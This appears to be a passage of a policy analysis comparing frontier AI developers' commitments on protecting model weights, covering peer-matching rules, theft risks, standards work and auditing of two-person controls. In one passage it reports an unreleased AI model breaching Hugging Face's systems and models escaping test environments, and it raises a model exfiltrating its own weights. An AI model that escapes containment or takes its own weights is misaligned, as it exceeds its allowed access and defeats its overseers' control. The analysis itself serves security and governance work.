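Distillation may matter less for a model that automates research than it does for today's models. A developer could use such a model only for its own work, so outsiders couldn't query it to distill it. Theft would then be the quickest way to get its abilities, so withholding the model makes strong weight security more useful.

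### Copying the methods

A rival without access to a model's weights or answers can still learn how it was made. According to Epoch AI, methods spread when researchers gossip or change jobs, and when engineers work backwards from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Often a rival only needs to know that something can be done. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one.

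Measures designed to guard huge files of model weights do little to protect training methods, which can fit in a short document. Even at a transfer speed of one megabyte per second, a one-megabyte description of the training method gets out in a second. Background checks and controls on insiders help protect both weights and methods. But a developer has few defences it would want to use against an engineer who takes a better-paid job and remembers what worked.

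But copying a method takes longer than copying weights. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, and the copier first has to find out which details matter. A competitor that can't steal the weights therefore still has to spend time and computing power that theft would have saved.

### Who the relevant organizations are

For models that automate research, the "relevant organizations" in Google's statement should include developers, cloud companies and anyone else who holds a copy of the weights. Amazon, for example, serves Anthropic's models to its customers from its own infrastructure, so it presumably has their weights. A thief might find a cloud company easier to break into than the developer.

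A developer that plans to publish its model has to be included early, because the others need its agreement before the model crosses the threshold. Based on late-2026 rankings, Moonshot and perhaps Amazon would have to be included within months of the leaders.

How much Chinese developers' security matters depends on who might steal the weights. The Chinese government probably has little need to steal from Chinese companies. CNAS reports that China's security services have already adopted models from DeepSeek and others. To keep the best models from that government, only the companies with better models than China's need to be secure, and nearly all of them are currently American. Security at those companies alone could therefore do a lot of good against what may be the most capable thief. Against criminals or a third country, Chinese developers matter as much as anyone else with a similar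 model, and their habit of publishing weights matters more than their defences against hackers.

Anthropic argues that democracies can secure a commanding lead in AI by 2028, partly by disrupting distillation and further restricting Chinese laboratories' access to computing power. The company has an obvious commercial interest in both measures, but its argument fits the finding that a lead is what makes security at a few companies worthwhile.

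### What a thief can do with little computing power

Google's case for SL4 assumes a thief with adequate computing power, and the best public evidence suggests that computing power is scarcer in China than the quality of Chinese models would imply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's newer chips and 8,000 older ones, with a combined computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

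That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. The shortage of computing power starts with chip production. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

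Suppose a thief has stolen a model that can do AI research and wants to train a successor designed by that model. A training run that takes one month on all of Colossus 2 would take about fourteen months at the Chinese site. If the thief also used half the site to run copies of the stolen model to do research, the training would take more than two years. The victim would still have its own copy and far more chips to run it on, so the thief would match the victim on the day of the theft and then fall behind again.

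A determined state could do better than this by combining several sites. CNAS lists smuggled chips and rented foreign computers among the ways Chinese developers already get round export controls. Wang puts total American capacity at about seven times China's, but several competing companies share it. If five companies had equal shares, each would have only 1.4 times the capacity of a Chinese programme that pooled everything. Pooling would be difficult because the chips are in different places and already in use, but a government that valued the stolen model highly enough might well try.

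## What frontier developers promise, and promises that depend on rivals

Google's recommendations can have their full effect only if other companies also follow them. The promises in those companies' safety policies are the best public guide to whether they will. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Some laws now require large developers to publish a policy, but each company still decides what level of security to promise.

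### Seven developers compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and in May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

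The table describes the February 2025 versions of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, and the August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The companies may have replaced these versions since then.

| Developer and version | Security level or attacker named | Trigger | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
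| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | SL3, then SL4 | AI progress has substantially sped up; then a model can do all the work of any Google AI research team | Recommendation; Google may judge less to be adequate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Roughly SL4 | AI doubles the pace of progress, or models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff | Recommendation to the industry; Anthropic won't commit to it alone |
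| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" security controls, with no RAND level | A model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Company policy, adjustable if a rival is less careful; rewrite announced |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders; more at the highest risk level, not yet specified | A model can do expert work by itself, including AI research | Company policy |
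| Amazon, February 2025 | None named | A model can replace human researchers and fully automate frontier development | Company policy |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | None for AI research | Statement about existing security |
| Meta, February 2025 | None for AI research | None for AI research | No promise on this risk |

Of the seven developers, only Google and Anthropic name SL4 for models that do AI research, and both present it as something the whole industry should adopt. None of the seven promises SL4 regardless of what its rivals do.

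The triggers also differ. If AI doubled a company's pace of progress while people still did a good part of the research, Google would recommend SL3 and Anthropic roughly SL4. The company would probably have reached OpenAI's "high" threshold earlier, since that requires only a very useful assistant, but OpenAI's controls don't correspond to any RAND level. A company could therefore follow its own policy and still have weaker security than another company's policy recommends for the same model.

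OpenAI has a second threshold, "critical", for models that can improve themselves without people. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for not specifying its responses at that level, though the 2025 framework says that development should halt until OpenAI has specified them. That written rule is stricter than anything Google or Anthropic now says about the same kind of model. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold, and it could change the rule by rewriting the framework again.

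### Google's rule on matching comparable models

Google lists several ways for a model at one of its research thresholds to have acceptable security. The model can have the recommended level, or Google can judge a different level adequate, for example if it matches or exceeds the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

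Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model that can automate research, and each protects it at SL3. Google recommends SL4 for such models. But Google could judge SL3 adequate because its rivals' security is no stronger, and keep developing the model without breaking its own framework.

This reasoning is sound, since stronger security at Google prevents less harm if a thief can easily get an equally good model from a rival. But the rule only allows Google to do less. Google doesn't promise to improve its security if a rival overtakes it.

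Google also doesn't say which rival it has to match if one is at SL2 and another at SL4, or how it would find out what security its rivals have, although developers publish little about this. It doesn't promise to announce that it has used the rule. It introduces the comparison with "e.g.", so it could also find its security adequate for some other reason.

Google is stricter about how people use its research models than about security. When it assesses safeguards against misuse, such as help with weapons, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Its list of considerations for research models omits this factor, so a rival's weak safeguards don't count in favour of weak safeguards there, although a rival's weak security can count in favour of weak security. Google doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a model that misbehaves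 inside Google does its damage whatever happens elsewhere, while the harm from a theft depends partly on what the thief could have stolen from another developer.

The rule would matter least if Google were clearly ahead. The first company with a model that automates research would have no comparable rival model whose security it could match, so it would need SL4 or another reason to accept less. Once two or three companies had such models, each could cite the others' security to justify less than SL4.

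### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each of its capability thresholds. One is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

At the threshold for automated research, the recommendations call for a strong argument that stolen weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thief. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. It also wants protection against insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive.

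Anthropic would set the required strength of security by the strongest plausible attacker outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime", so members of the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If the Chinese and American governments both joined and enforced such a regime, developers might no longer have to plan for the most capable attackers. An agreement could then make security cheaper as well as share the burden. It would have to be very reliable, though, because if a government cheated, its targets would be defended only against much weaker thieves.

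Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold does not specify a security level. The company promises to fund "moonshot" research into unprecedented security, which Anthropic (2026) said it had begun by April. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic does promise one level of security unconditionally, its ASL-3 standard, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model good enough to automate research could almost certainly do that too, so in practice ASL-3 is the minimum for such models. Anthropic's 2024 plans for the standard included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

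Since May 2025, ASL-3 has had an important gap, because it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic argued that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to get round a model's refusals than to steal the model, and said its main worry about AI research at the time was sabotage by the model itself. The first reason is fairly persuasive. The second was about a lower research threshold, which Anthropic has since dropped, and it doesn't apply well to a model that a hostile state could use to build better ones. A company can also stop a spy among its staff regardless of what its rivals do, so the collective-action problem is a weak excuse for leaving this gap open.

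### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes what the company will do in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

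If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay in this case too if it has to.

If a single competitor adopts a significantly better protection and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

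Anthropic will most likely be in neither of the first two situations. Several companies will probably reach the threshold within a few months of one another, so Anthropic would have no clear lead. It would also struggle to find strong evidence about its rivals' security, because they reveal so little. One secretive company would release Anthropic from the second promise, even if every other competitor could prove it was at SL4.

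The third promise has a cost condition. Some SL4 measures depend on special hardware and control of the data centre. A company like Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, might pay much less for them than a company that rents computing power. If Google adopted SL4, Anthropic could honestly conclude that doing the same would cost it more, and the promise wouldn't apply.

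Anthropic says these promises don't stop it from being more cautious, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something, but the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model suggests that Anthropic means it.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI deals with the same problem by reserving the right to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to find that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

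OpenAI's rule is better than Google's because OpenAI has to check the facts about its rival and the public learns that the rule is in use. It is also narrower, because it applies only when a rival *releases* a dangerous system. A company that uses an automated researcher only on its own work, with weak security, hasn't obviously released anything. Read literally, OpenAI's rule wouldn't cover that company's weak security, which Google could take into account.

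Whether an adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk depends heavily on how thieves choose their targets. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 2% chance of losing their weights in a year, and a careless third developer has a 20% chance. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 23.2%. If OpenAI then relaxes its security until its own risk is 10%, it is still better protected than the careless developer, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 29.4%, which most people would call a meaningful increase.

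But if a single attacker always goes to the easiest target, the total stays at 20%, and OpenAI could relax its security and truthfully say that the overall risk hadn't changed. A company can satisfy this condition more easily the more firmly it believes that security is useless unless everyone has it.

### Three developers that match one another

The effect of peer-matching depends on where developers start and which peers they match. Suppose three developers have models that can automate research. Each accepts SL4 as the recommended level but allows itself to match its peers instead, and does the least its rule permits.

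| Starting levels | Each matches its least protected peer | Each matches its best protected peer |
|---|---|---|
| SL2, SL2, SL2 | All stay at SL2 | All stay at SL2 |
| SL4, SL2, SL2 | All end at SL2 | Depends on who moves first |
| SL4, SL4, SL2 | Depends on who moves first | All end at SL4 |
| SL4, SL4, SL4 | All stay at SL4 | All stay at SL4 |

If all three developers start at SL2, each already matches the others, so all of them can call their security adequate and none has a reason to reach the level they all recommend. The same rule would keep them at SL4 if they all started there, because a developer that dropped to a lower level would no longer match the others.

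In the middle rows, one or two of the three developers start at SL4, and under the matching rule each must match its strongest rival. If only one starts at SL4, the two weaker developers have to catch up, but the strong one may drop to SL2 because both its rivals are there. If it drops before either of them has caught up, all three end at SL2. If two start at SL4, each obliges the other to stay there, and the third has to join them.

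When the result depends on who moves first, the lower security level is more likely, because a company can loosen its restrictions in a week, while some of the work needed for SL4 would probably take years.

Poor information makes this worse. Suppose all three companies start at SL4, but each underestimates the others by half a level and matches its estimate. After one round they are all at SL3.5, and after four they are at SL2, although none meant to do less than its rivals. Overestimates would raise their security levels in the same way, but a company has little reason to correct an underestimate that saves it money. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts would help, but Google's rule has no equivalent.

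Anthropic's promise to catch up with more secure rivals can only raise security. If three developers all made it and one reached SL4, the other two would have to try to follow wherever they could do so at similar cost, and the promise wouldn't permit the first to relax its security. But if all three started at SL2, the promise would have no effect until one of them improved its security for some other reason.

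OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective limits how far developers can lower their security. Suppose two developers are at SL4, a third is at SL2, and the first two both use OpenAI's clause. They could drop to SL3, but no further unless the third fell below SL2. SL3 is one level better than Google's rule might allow, though still one level below what Google recommends.

A matching rule could therefore do a lot of good in an industry that already had strong security. But outside estimates put current security at roughly SL2 to SL3, and at that level the rule is more likely to give companies a reason to stay where they are. Companies could largely fix this by adding a minimum, such as "match your best protected peer, and never fall below SL3".

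### Why Anthropic made its promises conditional

Before February 2026, Anthropic presented every measure in its policy as one it would take on its own, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now argues that such a pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safety and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

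This is a stronger argument against pausing than against SL4. A developer that pauses gives up its whole lead if the pause lasts long enough, while one that adopts SL4 keeps working at a slower pace. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell whether the argument covers SL4. The company does have relevant experience. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky stresses how much effort even the ASL-3 protections took.

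They also report an argument about honesty. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have required very expensive measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to decide that it hadn't crossed one. Separating the threshold from the measures removes that incentive.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three realistic choices. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause to avoid pausing. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last choice because they already doubted that the company would pause.

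Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own protection, though it would also press the American government to act.

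GovAI points out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to start from strong protection and could weaken it if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker protection and will strengthen it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two rules lead to the same level of security when companies know what their competitors are doing. Usually they don't know, and then the old rule leaves Anthropic with strong security while the new one leaves it with weak security.

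Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's policy will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, without adding the public risk reports Anthropic introduced at the same time. They say that a company that blames a collective-action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

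They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. This seems a particularly good idea for weight security. A company that fears an open-ended slowdown could still promise to spend, say, 3% of its budget on security every year. It would know the cost in advance, outsiders could check the spending fairly easily, and the company would be closer to SL4 when it needed that level of security.

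#### Whether a good example is enough

Amodei is more hopeful. He argues that responsible companies push others to improve by competing with them for staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then running two races and drawing others into both. That would be a bad trade if even the safety leader's standard is still far too low, as he thinks it is. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic doesn't need to lead to set one. He also worries that recruits may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

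His main criticism applies well to weight security. Matching the best company helps only if that company's security is good enough, and no developer has publicly shown that it can stop the standard operations of a capable state.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's split policy had its first real test soon after, on 10 November 2026, when the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from the performance of its current ones.

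One of the two ways a model can reach the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to this.

Anthropic instead based its criterion on the pace of progress. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies "effective scaleup", a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, by 9, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't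 necessarily double the rate of progress.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

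Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so a figure of 1.97 is too imprecise to show whether the threshold was crossed. Measurement is difficult partly because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, almost four months passed before the company said so, and a thief who broke in during that time would have found models from a company already past its own threshold. Anthropic's policy of counting expected acceleration is therefore an improvement on Google's acceleration level, which requires the speed-up to have happened.

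#### What changed for weight security

Anthropic says a threshold like this calls for security of roughly SL4 across the industry, but its policy didn't require the company itself to adopt that level. The policy required the company's own plan, including its security research, central records and risk reports. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

It's unclear whether the promises about competitors apply. They depend on a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic met the threshold through its overall pace rather than any one model. The day before the filing, it said it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could reasonably say that it has passed the threshold but doesn't yet have a highly capable model. The promises also cover a model it will "imminently" develop, so Anthropic may have to decide whether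 they apply as it approaches its next model.

Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the delay to the next model. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He doesn't mention the threshold or name a security level, so the passage doesn't show that the threshold caused the delay. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, the policy itself was still version 3.4.

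The episode gives some support to the argument about honesty. Anthropic declared that it had met a major threshold on the basis of forecasts, rather than waiting for firmer evidence. It might have been slower to do so if the declaration had forced it to adopt SL4 within weeks. But without that requirement, the declaration also demanded little of Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic withheld some of the forecasts behind it. Anthropic has said publicly that its models are approaching the point where it thinks everyone needs SL4, but it has no public date for reaching SL4 itself.

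### What outsiders know about actual security

A company may have better security than its policy calls for, or an impressive policy that it hasn't carried out.

The available ratings mostly measure the policies. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score only 52%.

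The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for tighter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta each a D. The low grades are no surprise given the institute's campaigning, but the ranking agrees fairly well with the comparison of promises above.

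Neither rating measures whether anyone could steal the weights, so a company with excellent security but a vague policy document would score badly. Both ratings came out before Google and Anthropic published their 2026 policies.

#### Thefts and leaks

The record of thefts is a more direct measure, but it is sparse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In early 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developer had already given the weights to an outside organisation.

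In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding had copied text from company files into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method wouldn't work for a terabyte of weights, but an insider at one of the best-defended companies in the world still took valuable material without anyone noticing for months.

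In the best-known break-in of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. Axios describes it as one of several incidents in which developers' models escaped their test environments. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights in that incident, but the breach makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model could get its own weights out.

A clean record is reassuring only if thefts would become public. Suppose five developers each had a 20% chance of having their weights stolen each year. The chance of no thefts in three years would be 3.5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the true risk was lower. But if only one theft in ten became public, the chance of a clean public record would be 74%, and that record would be almost no evidence of a lower risk.

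The public would probably not hear about many thefts. A spy agency that has copied a model wants to keep that secret, and the victim may never notice, or may notice and prefer to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it.

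## Shared voluntary standards and how to check compliance

None of the big developers promises to meet RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) unilaterally, and their promises to match one another only work if each can find out what the others are doing. A common standard could help with both problems. RAND's levels are the obvious starting point, but two companies can interpret the same level quite differently.

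A usable standard would need requirements specific enough that a company could fail to meet them, such as "No more than 40 named people can reach the weights." "Limit access to the weights" is too vague because any limit satisfies it. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify controls with measurable properties, such as encryption and separated networks, rather than just require adequate protection.

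The standard would also have to specify how companies show compliance and by when, so that no company falls behind its competitors by complying first. The deadline could depend on model capability instead of a calendar date, for example by requiring SL4 before any member uses a model that can automate research.

### The SL5 Task Force

The most detailed attempt comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project to work out how AI developers could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart, who leads it with Philip Reiner, said in her *Security* talk in May 2025 that the group had around 40 people. By March 2026, about 100 people were working on the technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The people thanked in its first draft standard include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security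 chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The draft states that contributing to it doesn't imply endorsement, and it includes no commitment by any company to adopt it.

In that draft, Thiergart and colleagues focus on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and adding security features to chips. They put the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks that each sit inside a single building and run only tested and approved code. As at SL4, a physical limit slows outgoing data. Researchers and AI models run experiments on a larger network around the enclaves, which is also cut off from the internet.

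This layout suits a company that is automating its research, because a model that writes thousands of experiments a day can run them in confined environments in the outer network without a person reviewing every line of code. But the layout could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because anything too large for the data limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft lists this as an open question.

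The draft is for SL5, while Google and Anthropic recommend SL4 or roughly SL4 for models that automate research. Gekker and colleagues list specifying what SL3 to SL5 require as work that still needs to be done. Under the draft, the company decides which models need the protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager certifies its secure buildings.

There is also no deadline for compliance. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. This preparation is useful, but the decision is still voluntary, and six months is a long time when the leading companies are only a few months apart. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, warns on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does.

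### Work at NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the American government agency that writes technical standards, mostly for voluntary use. The task force's draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, by adding requirements. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so a company would not have to start again. However, NIST wrote it for computer systems in general and left blanks for each organisation to fill in.

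NIST also has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for developers of the largest models and adds resources on protecting weights, but weight security is a small part of a broad document. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for every stage of an AI system's life.

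The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main point of contact with AI developers. Many developers have voluntary channels for sharing information with it, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a congressional subcommittee. In early 2026, CAISI also asked for comments on the security of AI agents, which are models that act on computers with some independence. Developers could one day use these channels to share evidence about weight security, but they would need an agreed standard to report against.

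Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Publications* page includes a July 2024 brief on basic security practices, an August 2025 report on outside assessments, and a May 2026 brief on reporting and responding to incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement, announced in March 2025, under which members tell one another about threats. All six members have joined. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to manipulate them or access them without authorisation, and dangerous capabilities. Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

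Sharing warnings helps most against attacks that would work on several companies. If one member finds an intruder using a flaw in software they all run, a prompt warning might protect the other five. But members don't learn from the agreement how well the others protect their weights, and a company could read every warning and still be at SL2. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

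A more formal effort began in June 2026. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invites companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write an American consensus standard on frontier AI risks. ANSI accredits the committee in charge, and Meserole supports the project. The standard covers frontier risk management in general, so it may require a company to have a security plan without specifying how good the security must be.

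### How experts ranked standards

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the field by Gekker and colleagues, reports that experts ranked setting security standards seventh among possible projects for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

The researchers first interviewed senior people in AI, security and policy. They then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined the list of projects and scored them. A project's importance was its average score. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be, counting organisational effort as well as money. The researchers combined importance, difficulty and how much others were already doing into a measure of cost-effectiveness.

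The ranking is only a rough guide. If one of the 14 people changes a score by three points, the average moves by about 0.2, which could easily reorder projects with similar scores. The standards also cover all of AI security, not just weights. Staff of Irregular, the security firm with a commercial interest in the agenda, helped design the method, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

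Still, the experts seem to have cared more about checking security than about writing rules for it. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, while standards didn't make that list. Specifications for top-level simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. These rankings fit a field that already has several frameworks but few ways to tell whether a company follows them.

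### Why SL5 needs help from government

RAND judged in 2024 that a company could not reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. Later work gives a better idea of what that help would be.

Background checks are the clearest need. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee fill in a private version of the form that the American government uses for security clearances, and would interview the most trusted staff and their references. They would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a private employer can use only the sources the law allows, so it can't look up whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted an applicant's family. The draft suggests that developers might get better checks through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legislation.

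Agencies also know things about attackers that companies don't. Gekker and colleagues point out that public reports cover only a fraction of real attacks, especially when the target is valuable, so a company that plans from public information may defend against last decade's methods. Agencies could share classified warnings and use what they know to test a company's defences, since no commercial testing firm can fully imitate a top state attacker.

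Government could also share the expense, or threaten foreign governments with consequences for stealing weights, which a company can't do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's weight security report, proposes a national sprint to reach that level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the U.S. government must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

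Some obstacles would remain even with this help. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection of data in memory depends partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to bypass it. Chipmakers also generally don't promise that their chips will resist an attacker with physical access. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing hardware that could resist physical tampering by a state. Counting from July 2026, the hardware would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, so it would miss the task force's target if the slower estimate is right.

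The case for government help is weaker for SL4, which is a less demanding goal. This kind of help would probably go only to American companies, which matters for the collective-action problem. A Chinese developer could hardly ask American intelligence to vet its engineers, so a standard that required such vetting could not cover the entire field.

### The two-person rule, from principle to audit

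Even a very simple security rule, such as one that no single person can copy the weights, shows how much a standard has to cover.

NIST's catalogue has a control for this called dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, but the organisation chooses which actions. A company could satisfy the control by requiring two approvals only for deleting the weights, while any engineer with access could still copy them alone. Thiergart and colleagues narrow this choice by telling companies to concentrate on operations involving protected models and the keys that decrypt them, though the company still writes the final list. They also require one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

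A testable standard might require approval from two people with separate logins before anyone can read, copy, decrypt or restore any copy of the weights, or change who may do so. It would cover backups and partly trained versions, because both are valuable to a thief.

Software can enforce this by refusing to act until both people approve. Cryptography can enforce it more firmly by splitting the decryption key between them. Suppose one digit of the key is 7. The system picks a random digit, say 4, for the first person and gives the second person 3, since 4 + 3 = 7. Someone who has only the 4 learns nothing about the key's digit, because the second person's digit could be anything from 0 to 9 (the system ignores tens, so 4 + 8 would make 2). If the system splits every digit this way, neither person can decrypt the weights alone.

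An auditor would first ask for a list of every copy of the weights and every account that can reach one, then look for copies missing from the list. The auditor would next check the approval system's settings and records. If 2% of copying operations went through with one approval, a random sample of 50 records would include at least one of them 64% of the time, and a sample of 150 would do so 95% of the time. But someone could copy the weights by a route that leaves no record, so the auditor would also want to watch an employee try to copy a harmless test file with one login, restore a backup alone, or add a second approver without anyone's permission.

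A company could pass much of this on paper without being protected. The second person might approve every request without reading it, which becomes likely if there are 200 a day. The two approvers might be a manager and an employee who doesn't dare refuse. One administrator might be able to edit the approval software or bypass it with an emergency account. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but rotation doesn't fix any of these problems.

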